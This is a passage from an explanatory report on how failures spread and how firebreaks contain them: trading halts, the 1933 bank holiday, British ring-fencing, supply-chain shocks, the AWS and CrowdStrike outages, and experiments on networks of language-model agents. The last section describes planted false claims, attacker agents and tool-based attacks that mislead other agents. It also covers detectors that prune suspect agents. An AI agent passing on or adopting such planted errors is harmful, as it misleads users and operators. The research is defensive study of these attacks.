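*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models how a trading halt affects prices when investors know about it in advance. In the model, a halt prevents investors from adjusting how much risk they hold, so what they will pay for shares changes as a halt approaches. Prices become lower and more volatile, and the market becomes more likely to reach the limit that triggers the halt as it gets closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The model shows that the effect can arise even if nobody panics, but not how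 strong it is in a real market.

US exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 index fell 7%. The index did not reach the next limit, a 13% fall, on any of those days. A working group of the exchanges later concluded that the halts had helped to calm the market.

The Chinese and US systems differed in ways that probably matter. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would close the Chinese market for the rest of the day, while in the US a further fall of six points would trigger another 15-minute pause. The US halts also happened in the same weeks as the run on prime funds. A company that needs to pay its staff has much more to fear from losing access to its cash for ten business days than an investor has from a short trading halt. A known trigger is therefore most dangerous when the cut would last long, the limit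 is close and investors lose little by leaving early.

### The bank holiday of March 1933

The US bank holiday of 1933 closed all the country's banks at once, after a month of partial closures. In mid-February, Michigan's governor closed the state's banks, and other states soon closed theirs or limited withdrawals. Each new restriction gave depositors elsewhere a reason to withdraw money before their own state acted. Banks also drew on their deposits in New York and Chicago, which spread the cash shortage to those financial centres.

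On 6 March, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt suspended banking throughout the country. Depositors could not have predicted the date from any published limit, and once the closure applied everywhere, they had no open bank to withdraw from. The closure was partly expected, since most states had already restricted their banks and people had been hoarding cash and gold for weeks.

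Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, and from 13 March the government let banks reopen if it judged them sound. William Silber argued in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009) that the Act, together with the Federal Reserve's commitment to supply reopened banks with currency, amounted to full deposit insurance. Depositors queued to bring their money back, and within about two weeks had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded.

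The bank holiday kept people from using their deposits for a week or more, and many waited far longer. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Friedman and Schwartz count more than 5,000 banks that did not reopen when the holiday ended, of which more than 2,000 never reopened.

We cannot tell how much of the recovery came from the 1933 closure itself, because the government also sorted sound banks from weak ones and promised support. The closure mainly kept depositors from emptying the banks while officials arranged that support. The state closures suggest that a cut without such support could make depositors elsewhere more afraid. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve stopped a run on prime funds with support alone, so a cut is not always necessary.

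### Measured effects of British ring-fencing

A ring-fence is always in place, so people have no reason to withdraw their money before it takes effect. Its drawbacks come from how banks and their customers adapt to it.

In *The Ring-Fencing Bonus* (2022), a Bank of England working paper, Erten, Neamtu and Thanassoulis found that banking groups subject to ring-fencing paid lower rates than comparable groups outside it in the repo market, where banks borrow for short periods against securities. Lenders might have been expected to charge ring-fenced groups more, because in the ring-fencing model in the chapter on bank contagion, a safer retail unit can leave the rest of the group riskier.

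Repo lenders seem to have regarded the restructured groups as safer. This is evidence of how the market judges risk, but it doesn't test the model directly. Repo lenders hold collateral, so they have less to lose from a failure than a bank that lends without it. Their rates also reflect other things about a group, such as its capital.

*Separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2020) examines how the reform changed lending. Before the reform, a banking group could use cheap household deposits to fund its investment bank. After the reform cut that link, the large groups put more of the deposits into British mortgages and reduced credit lines and other services to large companies. Households paid less for mortgages, but the large banks' market share grew. Smaller lenders, which faced stronger competition, took more risk.

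The fence therefore moved some risk to banks outside it. A regulator who watched only the ring-fenced banks would have missed this.

Neither study could measure how well the ring-fence contains a failure, because no large British group has had its investment bank collapse since the rules took effect in 2019. The benefit Parliament wanted is still a prediction, while the costs of running two separate banks recur every year, and this difference affects much of the argument about reform.

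### The British reform in late 2026

The UK government has kept the ring-fence but plans to loosen it. The threshold has already risen from £25 billion to £35 billion of retail deposits. Finance News Network's *UK Government Moves to Revamp Bank Ring-Fencing* lists Lloyds, NatWest, HSBC, Barclays and Santander UK among the banks covered.

HM Treasury set out the main plan in May 2026 in *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses*. A growth allowance would let the major banks use a limited part of their balance sheets more flexibly. The Treasury thinks this and a wider range of permitted products could together provide up to £80 billion of extra finance for businesses. The plan would also move detailed requirements from legislation into the rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, so that the regulator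 could change them faster.

Supporters of the changes argue that ring-fencing has become partly redundant, a case Bob Penn of the law firm A&O Shearman makes in *UK Ring-fencing Reform* (2026). Since the financial crisis, regulators have made banks hold more capital and liquid assets, and have prepared ways to wind up a failing bank without a public rescue. Penn argues that these measures have largely achieved the aims of ring-fencing, and that ring-fencing diverts investment from the British economy and puts British banks at a disadvantage abroad.

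Supporters of a strong fence reply that it protects deposits and everyday banking if another part of the banking group gets into trouble. When several bank chief executives called for the fence to be scrapped in 2025, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, opposed the idea. The newer safeguards have also never had to cope with the failure of one of Britain's largest banks, so calling the fence redundant means relying on one untested defence in place of another untested one. LBC's *Treasury launches reforms to ease ring-fencing rules on banks* notes concerns that the changes could increase risk, though NatWest and Santander welcomed the changes.

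The two main changes would open different kinds of link, and the growth allowance is limited in size. In the four-bank example, banks survived the failure of the other pair because each had lent it only a small amount. A firm limit on the allowance could protect the retail bank in a similar way, depending on the limit's size relative to the bank's capital and on whether later governments or regulators raised it.

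Shared services are harder to limit in this way. According to Finance News Network, a source at a large bank expected the new law to let a group's retail and trading banks share essential back-office functions, which the present rules prohibit. The PRA planned a consultation on shared services and said the aim was to reduce compliance costs while keeping important protections for deposits. If both banks rely on one payments system or team, its failure stops both, even if neither owes the other anything. The retail bank could also lose these services if the company providing them became insolvent, unless contracts and separate funding kept them going.

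The ring-fencing reform was still under way in late 2026. The Treasury had said it would carry out the reform through an Enhancing Financial Services Bill and later legislation. In July, Norman (2026) reported in *Reeves to make next steps on ring-fencing at Mansion House* that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was about to announce the next steps while banks pressed for an overhaul.

UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) tracks a broader Treasury bill that is also before Parliament. The House of Lords passed it to the Commons in September, and it was at committee stage there in late November. Its formal description covers financial services regulation in general and does not mention ring-fencing, so the bill's progress alone does not show how close the new rules are to becoming law.

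## Evidence from supply chains, companies and computing services

Most companies depend on parts makers, software suppliers and computing providers, and several companies can depend on the same one. Economists have measured how far failures spread along supply chains, and computing companies have published detailed accounts of some of their own failures.

### Weak ties, loose ties and slack

Long before cloud computing, organisational theorists asked how strongly the parts of a system should depend on one another. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), the source of Haldane's watchmakers, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In most companies, for example, people deal more with colleagues in their own department than with those in others. Each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, and over the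 long run the others affect it only through their overall state.

Simon's example is a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

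The eight-node graph shows how much more slowly a disturbance can spread between groups than within them. Suppose heat flows along every edge in proportion to the temperature difference, and each tie between A and B conducts 1% as well as an edge inside a group. If temperature differences inside a group halve every ten minutes, the difference between the groups takes almost three days to halve. Weak ties only delay this kind of spread, so they help most if someone can find the fault and cut the ties in time. If nodes fail only above a limit, weak ties alone can contain the failure, as they did for the banks that had lent only 3 to the other pair.

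The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that small differences can have large effects in nonlinear systems, which makes it harder to treat connected subsystems separately. The load-shift example behaves this way, since 2 extra units on one tie cut off B's whole supply from A.

Karl Weick's 1976 article on schools gave organisational research the term "loose coupling". Weick (1988), in *Loose Coupling*, traced the term to an earlier complaint that systems theorists treated interdependence as a constant when it is a variable. Labaree (2023), in *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems*, summarises the advantages Weick saw in loose coupling: a breakdown in one part of an organisation stays mostly in that part, units can adapt to local conditions, and the organisation spends less time and money on coordination.

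That last saving disappears when units have to act together. Labaree notes that loose coupling makes it hard for school reformers to pass changes down from the top or from one school to another. Separation can slow the spread of a repair for the same reason it slows the spread of a failure. Units that cannot draw on one another also need their own stocks, staff and spare capacity.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described tightly coupled systems, in which one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. He argued that serious accidents should be expected when a system combines tight coupling with complex interactions that operators cannot foresee. Extra safety devices can add to that complexity, so a barrier may itself contribute to an accident.

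### How far a disaster travels between firms

To measure how failures spread between firms, economists need a shock that hits some firms but not their trading partners. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) used 41 US natural disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. Listed US companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so the researchers could see who supplied whom. They left out pairs of firms with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, since the same disaster might have hit both.

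Suppliers' sales growth fell in the three quarters after a disaster. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, most clearly in the third and fourth quarters. This is a large effect, because these suppliers provided only about 2.5% of what their customers spent on producing goods. The fall depended heavily on how hard the supplier was to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat measured in three ways:

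| Sign that a supplier is hard to replace | Fall in customers' sales growth, hard-to-replace supplier hit | Fall, other supplier hit |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry makes mostly differentiated goods | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends heavily on research | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| It has many recent patents | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

If the supplier of a unique part fails, that failure alone can harm its customer, as one failed neighbour can under a contact rule. If the part is standard, other suppliers can make up the shortage, so healthy neighbours protect the firm as they do under a threshold rule. The buyer's remedy may then be to add a link to a second supplier or keep a stock of parts, both of which cost money all the time, like a standing firebreak.

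The damage from the disasters seems to have spread along active trading links. When a disaster hit a firm that had supplied the customer at some other time but was not supplying it then, the customer's sales growth did not fall. If the disasters had instead hurt both firms by reducing demand for their products, the customer's sales growth would probably have fallen in those cases too.

The damage also reached firms with no direct link to the one that was hit. If a carmaker cannot get engines, it buys fewer gearboxes, and there is no direct link between the engine maker and the gearbox maker for a planner to cut. When a disaster hit one supplier, sales growth at the customer's other suppliers fell by 3.8 percentage points. In total, each dollar of sales that suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales at their customers.

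In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the damage from the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 further along supply chains. Their data covered about half of all Japanese firms. They excluded firms headquartered in the four worst-hit prefectures and grouped the rest by how many trading links separated them from the disaster area, using firms at least five links away as the comparison group.

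In the year after the disaster, direct customers of firms in the disaster area grew 3.8 percentage points more slowly than the comparison group, and direct suppliers 3.1 points more slowly. The effect weakened with distance along the supply chain, to 2.8 points for customers' customers and 2.1 points for customers four links away. For suppliers four links away, it was 1.0 points. When the researchers randomly rewired the trading network and repeated the analysis, the effect almost disappeared.

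Some firms outside the disaster area may have owned plants inside it, which would make the spread look larger than it was. Among firms with a single plant, the effect on direct customers and suppliers was smaller, at 2.3 points, but still clear.

The 2011 disaster tested a standing firebreak in Japan's power grid. Eastern Japan runs at 50 Hz and western Japan at 60 Hz, and the converters between them could then carry only 1.2 GW. The disaster left the east about 7.3 GW short of generating capacity. The east had rolling blackouts and then a 15% cut in large users' consumption that summer, while energy production in the west stayed at about its earlier level. The weak link kept the power shortage out of the west but, as in Texas, it also limited how much power the west could send east. It did not stop losses from spreading through supply chains. Carvalho and colleagues found that western firms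 with trading links to the disaster area also grew more slowly as they lost parts and orders.

Carvalho and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the effect of cutting the trading links. They estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. In a model economy where the disaster area and the rest of the country did not trade inputs, the loss was 0.21 points. More than half of the damage therefore came from trading links. But this calculation leaves out what the country would lose in every other year without that trade, so it does not justify cutting the links.

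The two studies differ on how easily firms can replace inputs. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results best fit a model in which inputs can hardly replace one another. Carvalho and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.18 between inputs, so firms can partly switch from one to another. Much of the difference may come from the period studied. Carvalho and colleagues cite other estimates of 0.20 to 0.62 over a quarter, while their own is over a year. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that firms with partners in the affected areas tended to form new trading links. A sudden cut is therefore likely to do the most harm in the first months, before firms have found other suppliers.

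### Barriers inside software

Computing services can switch suppliers in seconds if engineers have prepared an alternative, but failures also spread between them in seconds. Engineers use four main barriers to contain these failures. A software circuit breaker counts failed calls to another service and pauses calls to it after too many failures. During the pause it returns an error or a stored answer, and later it lets a few calls through to check whether the service has recovered. Separate resource pools give each dependency a fixed share of memory, connections or workers. Cells are independent copies of a whole service, each serving a different group of customers. In a staged release, an update goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working.

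A circuit breaker has to open before the service it protects runs out of resources. Suppose a shop's website has 100 workers, each of which handles one request at a time, and it sends 50 calls per second to a payment service. If each call takes 0.05 seconds, the calls occupy only two or three workers. If the payment service stops answering and each worker waits ten seconds before giving up, all 100 workers are waiting within two seconds. Customers who only want to look at products then get no answer either. A breaker that opens after 20 failed calls would open too late, because the first call does not count as failed until ten seconds have passed.

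With a one-second limit, at most about 50 workers are waiting at once, and the breaker opens after about 1.4 seconds. A separate pool of 20 workers for payments would also protect the rest of the site, even with the ten-second limit. Neither barrier repairs the payment service, so customers still could not pay.

Splitting a service into ten equal cells would limit a fault in one cell to a tenth of the customers. Cells give much less protection if they all depend on one shared component or receive the same faulty update at once. They also need more spare capacity than a single shared service, because a quiet cell cannot easily take over work from a busy one.

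### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called Regions. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB, its database service, disrupted its Northern Virginia Region for more than 14 hours. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes how the failure spread.

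Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the network addresses of working machines. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan for these addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect from separate groups of data centres. The fault arose as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then met unusually long delays.
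2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor did not repeat its check, and replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its own much older one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted that plan because it was so old. This left the record with no addresses at all.

The deletion also stopped all the Enactors from applying later plans, so staff had to repair the record by hand. Running three independent Enactors protected AWS against the loss of a data centre. But all three could change the same record, and the fault occurred when two of them did so at nearly the same time.

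The failure then spread to services that needed DynamoDB, and the resulting backlog spread it further. In the table below, EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, and load balancers distribute traffic among such servers.

| Pacific time | What failed | What carried the failure | What held or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 11:48 pm | New connections to DynamoDB | The empty DNS record | Customers could still use copies of their data in other Regions, though updates were late |
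| From 11:48 pm | Management of EC2's physical servers | Regular status checks that needed DynamoDB | Virtual servers already running were unaffected |
| From 2:25 am | Launches of new virtual servers, after DynamoDB had recovered | A backlog of expired leases on physical servers | There was no set recovery procedure, so staff improvised by limiting new work at 4:14 am |
| From 5:28 am | Network connections for new virtual servers | A backlog of delayed network settings | Staff reduced the load, and delays were back to normal by 10:36 am |
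| From 5:30 am | Some load balancers | Health checks on servers whose network settings had not arrived | Automatic failover removed healthy capacity until staff turned it off at 9:36 am |

EC2's problems continued after DynamoDB recovered because they had become self-sustaining. EC2 can start a virtual server only on a physical server that has an active lease with its management system. When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed renewal that they expired again before the system could finish the work, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Cutting the link to DynamoDB at that point would not have helped. AWS staff cleared the queues by limiting incoming requests, much as grid operators shed load, and by restarting some of the management machines.

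The load balancers show how a barrier can spread a failure. Their health checks are meant to remove broken machines from service, but because network settings arrived late, the checks alternately failed and passed healthy machines. The extra work overloaded the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of machines out of service. In some cases, the remaining machines could not carry the traffic. The cut therefore did harm in the same way as opening one tie under a load-shift rule. Once AWS staff turned off the failover, the healthy machines returned to service and the connection errors stopped.

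Some effects crossed the boundary between Regions, which usually contains failures well. For about an hour and a half, customers in every Region who used one type of login could not run queries on the Redshift database service, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia. Customers who used a different type of login were unaffected. As with the control link between a3 and b4, a map of the intended dependencies would not have shown this link.

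AWS's customer support site switched to another Region as planned, but a system that held account data was returning invalid answers that blocked legitimate users. Engineers had designed the site to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but had not prepared for wrong answers. A circuit breaker that only counts errors would also miss them.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure, in September 2015, that also affected other services on the US East Coast. After the 2025 outage, AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, and slow incoming work in part of EC2 when queues grow. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage led engineers to debate whether to run services in several Regions or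 leave public cloud providers. A second Region would have protected many customers, as it did those with copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere, but only if their logins and other services did not depend on Northern Virginia.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside an operating system. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it released a small file for its Windows software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the file was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods. The file did not match what the installed software expected. According to The Stack, CrowdStrike did not notice the mismatch, and it caused the software to read memory outside the permitted area. Windows then crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

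CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had reached about 8.5 million devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that these were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

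The crashes had a common cause, and one crashed computer did not make the next one crash. Disconnecting a hospital's computers from one another would therefore not have saved any that had received the file. Differences in software did protect some computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, those running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use that file.

The faulty update spread through the links from CrowdStrike to each customer's machine, and a staged release would have limited the damage by delaying most deliveries. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had then stopped the release, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company has since added more deployment stages and acceptance checks.

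Releasing security software in stages leaves machines in the later stages exposed to new attacks for longer. How long to wait between stages depends on how quickly a fault appears. An hour would probably have been enough here, since the machines crashed when they loaded the file. The same wait would have helped much less with the AWS fault, which occurred only under a rare combination of delays and could have gone undetected through every stage of a release.

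### What incident reports leave out

These accounts help explain how barriers fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how often barriers work. AWS promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, such as a total loss of power or the failure of a large share of requests to manage a service. If a circuit breaker or a cell stops a fault from spreading, customers may barely notice, and there may be no public report. If a barrier worked 99 times in 100 and only the one failure became public, it would have failed in every case readers knew about.

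The companies also write these reports themselves. AWS gives the time of each stage to the minute, but not the number of affected customers or an estimate of their losses. Its report can show that turning off the automatic failover helped that morning, but not how many earlier outages it had prevented. A company that removed the failover permanently might therefore be worse off.

The supply-chain studies mostly avoid this problem because they start from disasters rather than known cascades. Barrot and Sauvagnat included customers whose sales held up after a disaster hit a supplier, so they could show that little damage spread from suppliers of standard parts. A computing company could similarly record every time a barrier acts, including false alarms, and what happens next. Engineers can also cause small failures on purpose and measure how far they spread with a barrier on and off.

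## Experiments on networks of AI agents

Most experiments on agent networks so far compare different layouts or instructions. Few remove links from a running network, so there is little direct evidence on firebreaks between agents.

### How one agent's mistake becomes another's input

Each agent in a network is a separate run of a language model with its own instructions and often its own tools. It has no access to the other agents' reasoning. It works from its context, the text that the software gives it, which can include the task, messages from other agents, files in a shared folder or notes in a shared memory. If agent j's output enters agent i's context, there is an edge from j to i. A shared file therefore creates an edge from every agent that writes to it to every agent that reads it, even if the designer didn't specify those edges.

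The text one agent passes to another usually doesn't show whether a claim was checked or guessed. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting failure in which agents treat each other's messages as trusted reasoning by default. Suppose a planning agent names the wrong version of a software library. A coding agent writes code for that version, and a reviewing agent confirms that the code matches the plan, so both later steps are consistent with the mistake.

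Most of the networks in these experiments have one of three layouts. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a hub agent gives tasks to workers and collects their results. In a mesh, all the agents read the same conversation.

### Where the error starts

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) tested six popular frameworks for building agent networks. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, CrewAI and LangGraph as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, each with three or four agents. The researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the agent that began the work, then counted how many agents relied on it. Every agent did in five of the frameworks, and 89% did on average in LangChain. Some of the networks included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop the error.

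In the two star networks, an error that began at the hub reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached an average of only 9.7% of the network in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. With four agents, averages that low mean that in most runs the error did not spread at all. All paths between workers run through the hub, so a worker's error spreads no further if the hub ignores it, while the hub's own errors reach every worker. These tests changed where the error began but did not cut any links.

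Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a contact rule that lets agents recover. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the error in round t, then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π (1 − β · s_j(t))], over all agents j whose output i reads

Here β is the chance that one exposure passes on the error, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it. If β is 0.37 and two neighbours hold the error, an unaffected agent adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

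To estimate β and δ, the researchers ran networks of five agents for five rounds and tracked how a meaningless codeword spread. The fitted β was 0.37 in the mesh, 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain. δ was at most 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the codeword. That might be because there is nothing to correct in a codeword, but δ was also no higher than 0.1 in later fits to false claims in unprotected networks.

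The paper uses the eigenvalue threshold from epidemic models, with δ as the recovery rate, to warn that errors may spread. This test fails for one-way chains. Their largest eigenvalue is zero, so the test predicts that no error will grow, yet errors reached nearly every agent in the chains. The eigenvalue measures whether an error keeps multiplying, but an error needs to be passed on only three times to reach every agent in a chain of four.

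The wording of an error also affects how easily it spreads. When false claims arrived in ordinary messages, plain ones seldom affected the final product, although they did in 47% of runs in one MetaGPT setting. Claims that looked credible affected it in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, but in only 32% to 52% in CrewAI. A map of the links would not have predicted CrewAI's lower rate, because LangGraph has the same star layout and almost always failed.

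The later a correction comes, the more work there is to undo. The agents had produced an average of one round of work based on the error when the correction came at the second step, and nearly four when it came at the sixth.

### Filtering messages instead of cutting links

Xie and colleagues propose a countermeasure that keeps every link and filters the messages sent along it. The filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence, for rewriting. The operator chooses how the filter treats the remaining claims. The fastest setting labels them as uncertain and lets them through, the balanced one checks those from influential agents, and the strict one checks them all.

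Researchers compared the filter with three other defences in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of a run.

| Defence | What it checks | Final product free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Each agent's own draft | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
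| AGrail | Whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | Each handover from one agent to the next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Claim filter, fastest | Single claims | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim filter, balanced | Single claims | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim filter, strict | Single claims | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

In a separate test, runs with no defence used about 7,400 tokens and took about 41 seconds, but only 2% ended without the false claim.

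Of the defences compared, the control-flow guard is the most like a firebreak. It blocks a handover that breaks its rules and looks for another permitted route. Like AGrail, which judges whole messages, it kept the false claim out of most final products but usually left the group without a usable result. The claim filter mostly avoided this problem because it could hold back one sentence and let the rest of the message through.

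Detecting errors without blocking them was nearly useless. With blocking turned off, the filter still used 35,000 tokens per run, but only 3% of the final products were free of the false claim. In the fitted model, the full filter weakens each edge. At the fastest setting, it lowered β in LangGraph from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents holding the false claim from 80% to 18%.

Even with the filter at its strict setting, LangGraph ended up with the false claim in 23% of runs under one kind of disguise. The filter's checks relied on GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the tests, and a company may not have one as complete for its own work.

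### Cutting off suspect agents

G-Safeguard does remove edges during a run, which makes it an emergency firebreak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe a procedure that repeats after every round of messages:

1. A program converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and attaches them to a graph of who wrote to whom.
2. A graph neural network, a model that judges each node partly by its neighbours, estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
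3. The program removes all outgoing edges of the agents it flags. They can still receive messages, but nobody reads what they write in the next round.

Wang and colleagues' method assumes no particular spreading rule. They trained the detector on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, then used it on networks of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 agents, arranged as chains, trees, stars and random graphs. They planted attackers that fed false information to the others and measured the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful answers.

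The largest improvement came in a star network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions. Before the agents exchanged messages, 25% of them were wrong. After three rounds, this had risen to 74% without pruning and 29% with it. Pruning prevented nearly all of the increase but did not bring the share of wrong agents below its starting level.

A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked in much larger networks:

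| Agents | Misled after three rounds, no pruning | Misled after three rounds, with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

Pruning sometimes made things worse. When the attack came through the agents' tools, the share of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents that were misled was higher with pruning than without it in all four layouts, for example 25% instead of 17% in the star. This may be because the detector cut off sound agents whose messages would have corrected the others.

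Attacks also made the groups' final answers worse. In densely linked networks of DeepSeek-V3 or Llama agents without pruning, the majority answer to common-sense questions was right less than half the time. The 39% "performance recovery" that Wang and colleagues report for the 65-agent network is the fall in the share of misled agents, from 50.8% to 11.5%, not the improvement in the group's performance on its task.

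The value of automatic pruning depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 75% accuracy in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, but accuracy does not separate missed attackers from false alarms. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) later tested G-Safeguard with GPT-5.4 agents and fixed the false-alarm rate at 5%. It detected 62% of cascades in AutoGen and 58% in a debate framework, but fewer than half within five turns of the attack.

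Suppose one run in a hundred contains an attack. In 10,000 runs, a detector with these rates catches about 62 of the 100 attacks and raises about 495 false alarms. Eight of every nine automatic cuts would then be made in a healthy network. Automatic cuts could still be worthwhile if they do little harm, for instance if the operator can restore the link after a quick check, but not if they usually ruin the task, as the control-flow guard's interventions did.

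CASPIAN, the detector that Venkatesh and colleagues propose, detected 87% of cascades in AutoGen and 84% in the debate framework at the same 5% false-alarm rate. It estimates how well one agent's activity predicts what another does next, across messages, shared memory, tools and executed actions, so it can detect influence that does not pass through messages. At that false-alarm rate, false alarms would still outnumber real detections by more than five to one in the example above. In its best setting, CASPIAN correctly identified the agent where the cascade began 86% of the time, so an operator who cut off the identified agent would pick the wrong one about one time in seven. Venkatesh and colleagues tested detection and tracing but did not remove any edges.

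### How many links a group should have

Extra links let agents compare more answers, but they also expose more agents to each mistake. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (July 2026), Niu, Shu and Zhao worked out when a network can have enough links for accuracy without having so many that errors multiply.

Each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and one answer from each neighbour. If each answer independently has a 65% chance of being right, an agent needs 16 neighbours for its vote to be right 90% of the time.

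Errors spread by a contact rule, and agents can reject or later correct them. An early error misleads an average of

R = q · τ · λ

further agents. Here q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error, τ is the average number of exposures that a misled agent causes over one edge before correcting itself, and λ is the network's largest eigenvalue. Errors tend to die out if R is below 1. Since λ is never smaller than the lowest number of neighbours that any agent has, a network in which everyone has at least k neighbours has an R of at least q · τ · k. If everyone has exactly k neighbours, R equals this minimum, and the usable range is

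k needed for accuracy ≤ k < 1 / (q · τ)

With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, the upper limit is 25 neighbours per agent, so a network of 32 agents is both accurate enough and safe when each agent has 16 to 24 neighbours. If agents are twice as easily misled, the limit falls to 12.5 and no number of neighbours meets both requirements. The operator then has to make the agents better at rejecting errors.

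This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first, used for the vote, is that the agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model may share a misconception, which is a common cause, and if all 17 voters share it, their vote is no better than a single answer. The second, used for the upper limit, is that each extra edge adds exposure. Niu and colleagues prove that R is the same for every layout if each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours. Removing an edge then strengthens the sender's other edges, as when a bank drops a borrower but keeps lending the same total.

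The researchers also ran an experiment with six agents, all using the model grok-4.3. They ran the same 36 tasks in three layouts, each with one agent that started with a false answer. On 12 of the tasks, they let the error spread until it stopped.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours misled in the first step | Share of exposed neighbours misled | Other agents misled in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
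| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The set-up almost guaranteed this result, which makes it weaker support for the theory than it appears. Each agent saw a reliability rating for its own source and one for the other agent's report. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the information with the higher rating. Two of the six sources had lower ratings than the report, so the agents with those sources were always vulnerable to the error and the other four never were. Anyone could have calculated the first-step figures beforehand. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposures, but it provides little evidence of how often agents mislead one another in ordinary work. It also compared three fixed layouts without cutting any links, and it did not measure how much the extra links improved accuracy.

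Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how accurately groups of agents answered exam questions from many subjects. They compared network layouts with different numbers of links, changing one agent's answer to a right or wrong one and observing how this affected the group's decision. Groups with a moderate number of links were the most accurate. Very sparse networks lost useful information, and very dense ones passed on too many errors.

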